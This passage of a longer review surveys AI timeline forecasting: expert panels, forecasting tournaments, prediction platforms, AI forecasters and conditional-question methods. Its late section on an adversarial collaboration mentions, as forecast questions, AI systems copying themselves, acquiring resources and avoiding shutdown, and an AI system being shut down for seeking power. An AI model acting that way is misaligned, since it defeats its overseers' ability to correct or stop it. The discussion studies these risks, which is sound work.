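Surveying the same panel repeatedly can show whether its members are changing their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and planned to run it for three years. At launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The panellists also explain their reasoning, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves.

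In the first three waves, only 32 of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, such as economists and AI company staff, showed a statistically significant difference. That is 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. Individual experts still disagree a great deal. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to the uncertainty each expert expresses. So about half of the variation would remain even if the experts' central forecasts agreed.

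Wave 8, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. Respondents compared AI's expected impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among experts who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Superforecasters moved further, from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap with the experts. Of these experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one level. Because the repeated question was about AI's impact, the comparison doesn't show how far the panel's AGI dates have moved.

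The panel has also been too cautious in some near-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark had only 15 problems, however, so a single lucky answer would have raised the score by almost seven points.

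A similar thing happened during Wave 8. Panellists forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI system would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated benchmark progress in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

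These are selected examples, and a fair assessment needs scores for all the questions that have come due. The institute said at launch that several questions would resolve by the end of 2025 and that it would use them to identify the most accurate people and groups, but it apparently has not published those scores yet. Later waves have added many questions that nobody can score soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers Wave 9, which asked about catastrophes and democratic backsliding. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in Wave 10, in June and July 2026, the median expert predicted an American life expectancy in 2100 of 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow.

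LEAP has also had a wording problem. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate would also answer 23% if they expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP*, its launch announcement.

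### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts differed widely among themselves. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

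An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the prize problems, followed in November 2026, about fourteen months after the survey. Whether this makes the median expert's forecast wrong depends on the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognises the solution. The Clay Institute will do so only if mathematicians generally accept the proof and at least two years have passed since publication. Mayland therefore gave a probability of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

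The Riemann proof can't meet these rules before late 2028. The experts' 10% forecast for 2027 will therefore almost certainly get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI helped to prove the hypothesis more than a year before the deadline. Their 20% forecast for 2030 will score 0.64 if recognition comes in time and 0.04 if it doesn't. That score will depend on how fast the institute works, which has little to do with AI. The institute took over seven years to recognise the only earlier solution, so a score of 0.04 is quite possible.

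The forecast for 2040 is more revealing, because a delay of a few years hardly matters over that long a period. The median expert still gave a 40% chance that AI would not have contributed to a recognised solution by then. In their written explanations, many people with low forecasts said that these problems needed deep new concepts that current kinds of AI could not produce. People with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one. The sceptics were wrong about the technology, although one event does not show that the optimists are generally better forecasters.

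Other groups expected a harder target to take longer. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the averaged forecast for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem without further human input was later than the forecast for HLMI. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. It required the AI system to work independently and the proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. A proof that people produced with AI's help may not count for either question.

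### What more answers can add

Surveys are good at measuring expert opinion. With enough respondents and unchanged wording, they can detect a real shift, such as the one between 2022 and 2023, and a panel can also show which experts changed their minds and why. A government can use this to check whether its plans depend on an assumption most experts reject, or whether expert opinion has changed since it made those plans.

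Surveys do much less to reduce uncertainty about the date itself, and larger samples won't fix this. Suppose each expert's answer has a personal error with a standard deviation of 20 years, and the experts also share an error with a standard deviation of 10 years, perhaps because they all expect progress to continue at its recent pace. Averaging removes most of the personal error but leaves the shared error, so a survey of 100 people would have a typical error of 10.2 years and a survey of 1,700 people would have one of 10.0. The 2022 results suggest that shared errors are large, since the experts' forecasts as a group were wrong in the same direction for nine milestones.

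Another large survey of the same kind would therefore update the 2047 estimate but probably not make it much more reliable. Panels like LEAP are more likely to improve accuracy, because they can identify which members forecast well and give their answers more weight. This requires published scores and questions that resolve soon, under rules based on what AI can do.

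## Forecasting tournaments, prediction platforms and AI forecasters

A forecasting tournament asks many people the same questions and scores their answers once the outcomes are known. Prediction platforms such as Metaculus do this year-round, let anyone take part, and publish a combined forecast for each question. AI systems have competed with people in both since 2024. These projects have produced a record of scored forecasts, which most expert surveys lack. But nearly all of that record covers questions that resolved within a few years, and the AI milestones people disagree about most may be decades away.

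### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. It had 172 questions on subjects including AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. Participants forecast alone and then in teams, and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

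Sources differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Bridget Williams, who wrote up the questions on biological risks with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is probably right, because she also reports that 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

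By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). A shorter account, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
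| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These percentages appear to be the chances the forecasters gave to a result at least as good as the real one. A calibrated forecaster would average about 50% on this measure, because results should exceed the median forecast about half the time. If the four results were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. If the results all rose and fell together, the odds would be about one in ten and one in four. The real odds are somewhere in between, since the same advances in language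 models helped with all four. So the superforecasters probably leaned towards predicting slow progress, but the evidence that the experts did is weaker.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters didn't, or experts in general may expect more from the technologies they study, a tendency that happened to make their 2022 forecasts about AI more accurate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about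 equally accurate.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. It may have slightly beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. Anyone paying for forecasts should therefore ask for a comparison with trend extrapolation, which costs almost nothing.

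Discussion doesn't always improve forecasts either. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) point out in *Language models surprised us* that the tournament's experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost only about $100–180 million. Cotra expected one to cost over $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader of the tournament's full report, the experts started with much higher figures and lowered them after talking to the superforecasters. One argument for low figures was that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years.

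### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The institute had hoped to use short-run scores to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of existential risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Superforecasters tend to think existential risks are lower than experts do, but they were not more accurate than experts in this tournament, so their record here is not a reason to prefer their view. Across the whole sample, the more accurate participants did not lean towards either view. A strong relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk would almost certainly have shown up in a sample of this size.

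But the result does not show that short-run forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The institute correlated short-run accuracy with estimates of long-run risk, because nobody yet knows who is right about 2100. Suppose the true risk is moderate, the best short-run forecasters all call it moderate, and the worst give estimates scattered widely above and below it. Short-run skill would then predict long-run accuracy perfectly, but its correlation with estimated risk would still be zero. The participants were also fairly similar in ability, and few of the 38 questions were about AI, so the scores could not separate the participants very well.

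The comparison also concerned the size of risks rather than the date of AGI, and someone can expect AGI in 2029 and still think it will be safe. The closest evidence on dates is the Epoch AI comparison mentioned earlier, which covered only one year and found that people who expected HLMI early were about as accurate as those who expected it late.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight. Eight years is still shorter than the range that matters for many AI timelines, but it is much closer than three.

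### Benchmark forecasts from 2021 to 2023

The idea that forecasters always underestimate AI owes a lot to a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, began in 2021. He commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, they predicted 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and 67.5%, both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals.

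Forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks, which measured computer vision. Progress on video recognition was slightly faster than they expected. On a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs, the best score was 66.6%, below the 70.4% forecasters had predicted.

The MATH result also depended on lucky timing. Cotra and Piper note that Google published Minerva, which scored 50%, one day before the deadline, and that the best published score until then had been about 7%. If the deadline had been two days earlier, the same forecast would have been too high. Progress on a benchmark can come in a few large jumps, so a forecast for a fixed date can look accurate or badly wrong depending on whether a jump comes just before or just after that date.

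Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters hadn't tried hard enough, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question and the website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score. The June 2022 score was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast.

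Results were different in the second year, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt's (2023) comparison of several sets of forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast distribution, and the MMLU result of 86.4% at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did, but the Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly again. Steinhardt had publicly warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because simply combining two existing methods would give about 74%.

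The tournament's participants had made forecasts only for 2024 and 2030, so he ranked the AI experts above the superforecasters only provisionally. In an early round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 had been 55%. They had not anticipated Minerva, which came out midway through that round and almost reached that score.

Some people already knew the answers to these questions. One regular entrant stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Better forecasting is an indirect way to find out what a company has already measured, and companies could remove this part of the uncertainty by disclosing their results earlier.

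### Metaculus's record on AI

Metaculus ran a larger tournament on AI progress, with 111 questions and prize money. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but it did find opposite biases on different types of question. The crowd underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. It also overestimated economic indicators, but by so little that chance could explain it.

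Prieto doubts the evidence shows that AI improves faster on tests than people expect but affects the world less than they expect. Some of the computing questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The worst misses on computing came from a surge in graphics processor prices, which he attributes to pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Most of the questions came due before ChatGPT's release or soon after it.

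The crowd's accuracy was unimpressive. Its average log score on the AI questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. In this version of the score, higher is better and a completely flat forecast gets zero. A Metaculus employee called the comparison unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. Still, Prieto found no sign that the crowd did worse on questions with two-year horizons than on those under a year, or better on questions with more forecasters.

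### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 people took part. They expected AI to advance quickly, and half of them thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2030. Some also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with the results.

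| Question | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
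| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained the result, which is almost perfect calibration. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication and may not have recalculated the share of ranges that contained it.) Calibration on revenue was much worse.

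The near-perfect medians were partly due to luck. Forecasts for FrontierMath made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were well below the result, and those made afterwards were slightly above it, so the errors partly cancelled. The RE-Bench result came from a model that attempted only five of the seven tasks, and other leading models might have scored higher.

Some participants thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on Cybench, a hacking test, in case these attracted scrutiny, but the companies published them. The revenue question gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. By the end of 2024, the companies were earning at a rate of about $6.4 billion. The outdated figure explains only part of the error. Many participants assumed that revenue would double or triple, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point, but it grew nearly fivefold.

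Survey participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three ratings. Participants correctly expected models to struggle to invent new kinds of threat, but underestimated how much models could help people with only basic training.

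### Do people always underestimate AI?

Forecasters have sometimes underestimated AI and sometimes overestimated it. They clearly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, but they have overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, the robustness of image classifiers, the growth of computing power and the public's concern about technology. Cotra and Piper note that progress in language was faster than AI researchers expected in the 2016 survey, but progress in game-playing and robotics was slower.

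Prieto's findings fit the weaker claim that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate real-world effects, but the revenue forecasts contradict it. Participants in the AI Digest survey were more bullish than almost anyone, yet they still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

The largest underestimates came when a new method broke the trend, as Minerva did on MATH and as ChatGPT did for many of the milestones in the 2022 researcher survey. Forecasters seem to do better once a trend is established. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after a year of practice, and the 2025 benchmark forecasts were good. Raising every forecast by the same amount would therefore be a mistake. Adding ten percentage points to every 2025 benchmark forecast in response to the surprises of 2022 would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

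Distributions over AGI dates therefore need a long early tail, because a new method could again break the trend. The median is harder to correct, because a crowd that underestimates this year's benchmark scores may have misjudged the pace of progress or how quickly people tune their systems for popular tests. Only the first mistake would make its AGI date too late.

### Platform dates for AGI

In 2020 the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was roughly fifty years away. By 2023 it had moved to the early 2030s. It has moved much less since then, and in early December 2026 it was April 2030.

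Resolution rules are unlikely to explain much of the first shift. Different framings of one definition can move an estimate by ten to fifteen years, according to Sarma and colleagues, but this date moved by about forty. It became earlier as language models improved sharply, and researchers in the AI Impacts surveys also gave earlier dates for HLMI in 2023 than in 2022. But the platform's membership changes, so some of the shift may have come from new members.

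The rules may better explain why the date has barely moved recently. They also require a system to assemble a model car, so as software gets closer to passing the other tests, the date depends more on when forecasters expect robots to be able to do this.

The Metaculus date is 17 to 20 years earlier than those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, and differences in the questions' rules do not easily explain the gap. The panel's definition excludes physical work, which should make its dates earlier, but it covers every mainly non-physical occupation, which could be harder than passing a set of tests. The two groups probably also disagree about AI. Metaculus forecasters choose to answer the question, and those who think AGI could plausibly arrive soon may be more interested in it.

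One question in the 2022 tournament had an odd resolution rule that depended on whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These answers combine forecasts about AI and about Bostrom's opinion.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes research, published in October 2026, on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms predicted, but forecasts on some highly consequential subjects were systematically biased. Good calibration on elections and interest rates is therefore only weak evidence that platforms can reliably forecast when AGI will arrive.

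### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have improved quickly at the ordinary forecasting questions that tournaments use. The most accurate systems usually combine several models with other software. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, gets forecasts from several models, and uses another model to evaluate their reasoning and produce the final probability.

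The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. It generates some questions automatically from data series, such as share prices, and takes others from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the platform questions, which no named system had done before. In the year to October 2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, AI systems had pushed the median member of the public from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd.

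The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. The institute acknowledges that this adjustment grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result, but its objections are reasonable. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams, which research has found to be more accurate than individuals.

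A reader of an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, raised the opposite objection. ForecastBench compares one AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of the crowd's individual members. So the baseline may understate how well a good team forecasts and overstate how well one good forecaster does.

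Copying is a more serious problem, because AI systems can see the current market price on platform questions. Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* tested 527 sets of ForecastBench forecasts against a rule of repeating the price. None beat that rule after correction for multiple tests, and 442 did worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, but neither has clearly shown that it can add information to the market price on these questions.

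The questions may also have little to do with what a planner wants to know. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that ForecastBench has included questions on chess players' ratings, and Metaculus's tournaments for AI systems have included questions on podcast rankings.

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by paying ten professional forecasters to compete each season. It hides their forecasts from the AI systems, and compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for each season, where a negative number means that the professionals won:

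| Season | AI team's average score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means that the AI team gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means about a quarter of a percent less. The professionals were still ahead in summer 2026, but the difference was far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system, down from nine in the spring.

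Other results are more favourable to AI. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, partway through the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster, had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best people, though he now works with an AI forecasting company. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT were only about six months behind the specialised systems.

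Together, these results suggest that the best AI systems and the best people are now about equally accurate on short-run questions. A new round of superforecaster predictions would give a firmer answer. The institute planned one for autumn 2026 but apparently has not published results yet. Good Judgment says that a round designed like the last one would only produce newer human forecasts that would also go out of date. It would prefer a contest in which people can update their forecasts and decision-makers choose the questions.

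### What cheap forecasts add to a long-run date

Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. AI systems can answer far more questions for the same money, so cost no longer limits the supply of short-run forecasts much. It is less clear how much we can learn about AGI from these forecasts.

A perfect forecast of next year provides evidence only a year before everyone has it. Anna, the hypothetical forecaster with a median of the end of 2040, thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. If she learns that it won't arrive in 2027, her median moves by one year, to the end of 2041. Forecasts of benchmark scores or revenue could move her median further if she has a view about how these relate to the milestone, but she could also wait a year and look them up. The early evidence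 is valuable mainly to people who must make decisions before then. If AGI might arrive in 2029, a year is a large part of the time they may have left.

Short-run questions can also identify good forecasters, whose long-run forecasts might then deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues cite a tournament sponsored by the American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do much better than average. They recommend frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, but call extending this approach to long horizons an open problem. The lack of any correlation in the 2022 tournament suggests that the problem will be hard to solve.

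AI forecasters do not easily solve this problem. Researchers can't fairly test a current model on forecasts of events between 2010 and 2025, because its training data includes accounts of what happened. Some habits that improve short-run scores might also make long-run forecasts worse. In its standard instructions, Metaculus advises its own AI systems to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This makes sense when about two-thirds of yes-or-no questions resolve "no", as they did in the spring 2026 tournament, but it could lead the systems to predict AGI too late.

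Asking more AI systems won't fix such errors. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the best ten. Good systems may also share mistakes. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the ten best-placed outside developers who responded to a survey after the spring tournament all used recent models from one company, OpenAI.

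It is also uncertain whether forecasters will get much better. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* argues that AI will level off at or slightly above the accuracy of top humans if they are already close to a limit on how predictable events are, and may go far beyond them otherwise. The next year or two should show which is happening on short-run questions. The Forecasting Research Institute or others could start a longer record now, at little cost, by collecting AI systems' forecasts on the 2022 tournament questions that resolve in 2030.

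## Finding near-term questions that bear on long-term forecasts

Short-run forecasts are now easy to get, but somebody still has to choose the questions, and the answers to most of the usual ones would hardly change anyone's mind about when AGI will arrive. Some researchers have therefore looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would bring two disagreeing forecasters closer together.

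### How far one answer should move a date

A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives to one event assuming that another happens, such as the chance of AGI by 2035 if an AI system completes a month-long software project by the end of 2027. Forecasters can calculate it with Bayes' rule, using odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. They multiply their current odds of AGI by 2035 by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a system completes the project in time if AGI will arrive by 2035, divided by the probability that it does so if AGI won't.

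Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2035. She thinks an AI system has a 60% chance of completing the software project in time if AGI will arrive by 2035, and a 20% chance otherwise. A "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.

- Before the answer, her odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.
- After a "yes", they are 0.43 × 3, or about 1.29, which is a probability of 56%.
- After a "no", the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. Her odds fall to about 0.21, which is a probability of 18%.

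She gives "yes" a 32% chance. Weighted by the chance of each answer, 56% and 18% average to 30%, which is her current estimate. This always holds for a consistent forecaster, because anyone who expects an answer to raise their estimate on average should raise it now. It also limits how far confident people can expect their estimates to move. Someone who gives an event a 0.1% chance can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of raising that estimate to 1%.

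How much an answer moves the median depends on the rest of the distribution. Anna, the hypothetical forecaster whose median is the end of 2040, gives a 29% chance of arrival by the end of 2033. If the same likelihoods applied to arrival by that date, a "yes" would move her median to early 2033 and a "no" to early 2044.

The answer to one question often does little to settle a disagreement between two forecasters, even when they agree about what it means. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the same likelihoods but starts at 5%. A "yes" moves him to 14% and widens the gap between the two from 25 percentage points to 43, while a "no" moves him to 2.6% and narrows the gap to 15 points. Either answer multiplies both forecasters' odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes.

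People converge much more if they disagree about the answer to the near-term question itself. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give an invented example in which Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 and Bob thinks there is a 40% chance. Both would say 90% if AI causes extremely fast economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. They disagree only because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will agree by 2030.

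### How experts built conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has used these ideas in two studies of the risk that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, which is related to AI timelines but distinct from them. In the first study, superforecasters gave about a 53% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and the experts who answered gave 60%. Yet the superforecasters' average estimate of the chance of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 17%. A question that helps forecast risk may therefore not help forecast dates, and vice versa.

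For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance of extinction. They then named plausible events that would substantially change their estimate, at successive dates (typically 2030, 2050 and 2070), and gave the new estimate for each. These answers form a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at each event and shows the chance of extinction at the end of every path. A separate team turned the events into 75 questions with clear resolution rules.

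Eight superforecasters rated all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose a smaller set for a survey that allowed about 20 minutes per question, and 11 experts each answered some of these. For each question, respondents estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of extinction if the answer was "yes".

The researchers scored a question by the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the person could expect its answer to remove. They measured uncertainty at probability p by its entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). The question that moved the forecaster from 30% to either 56% or 18% scores only 12%, so a score of 5% is better than it sounds. The score measures changes in belief, so a question can score well without affecting any decision.

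| Question | Superforecasters' average score | Experts' average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and demonstrably safe | 0.37% | 14.71% |
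| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 (from Metaculus) | 0.14% | 4.19% |

The researchers also had superforecasters rate ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of 13 questions from the interviews scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions resolving in 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). The difference for later questions was similar in size but not statistically significant.

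This comparison favours the interview questions because the researchers chose most of them for high scores in the first round, partly from the same eight superforecasters, but chose the platform questions for popularity. One superforecaster also had a large effect on the score of the top question for 2030. They gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold if it happened, which produced a score of about 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. The study is decent evidence that people can find better questions by looking for them, but its ranking of individual questions is unreliable.

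Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) put four of the most informative questions to a larger public, together with conditional forecasts of extinction.

### What two months of argument changed

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on what evidence would test those views. Rosenberg and colleagues ran one in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants debated online and held regular one-to-one calls in which each summarized the other's views.

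The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates cited how governments and the public had responded to AI risk, not arguments from the other side. Participants could describe their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding is probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

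Such a result isn't unusual. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them. The strongest crux was whether METR, or a similar organization, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But for a typical pair, it would reduce a gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about one point on average.

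The gap would narrow mainly if METR did not find these abilities. The median concerned participant would then lower their estimate from 25% to about 23%. The median sceptic gave METR only a 1% chance of finding the abilities, but would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it did. Capability evaluations matter here because the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. A few concerned participants would have been reassured if METR found the abilities, because it would show that evaluators could catch the danger in time.

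Many popular topics were not cruxes. Whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year until 2030 made no difference to the median member of either group. Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If leading AI safety researchers halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6%, while the median sceptic wouldn't change theirs.

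The groups disagreed much more about some dates than others. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that the second question doesn't make clear whether people deferring to trustworthy AI advisers would count as AI replacing humans. The 405-year gap may therefore partly reflect different readings of the question.

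### Why agreement about next year is not enough

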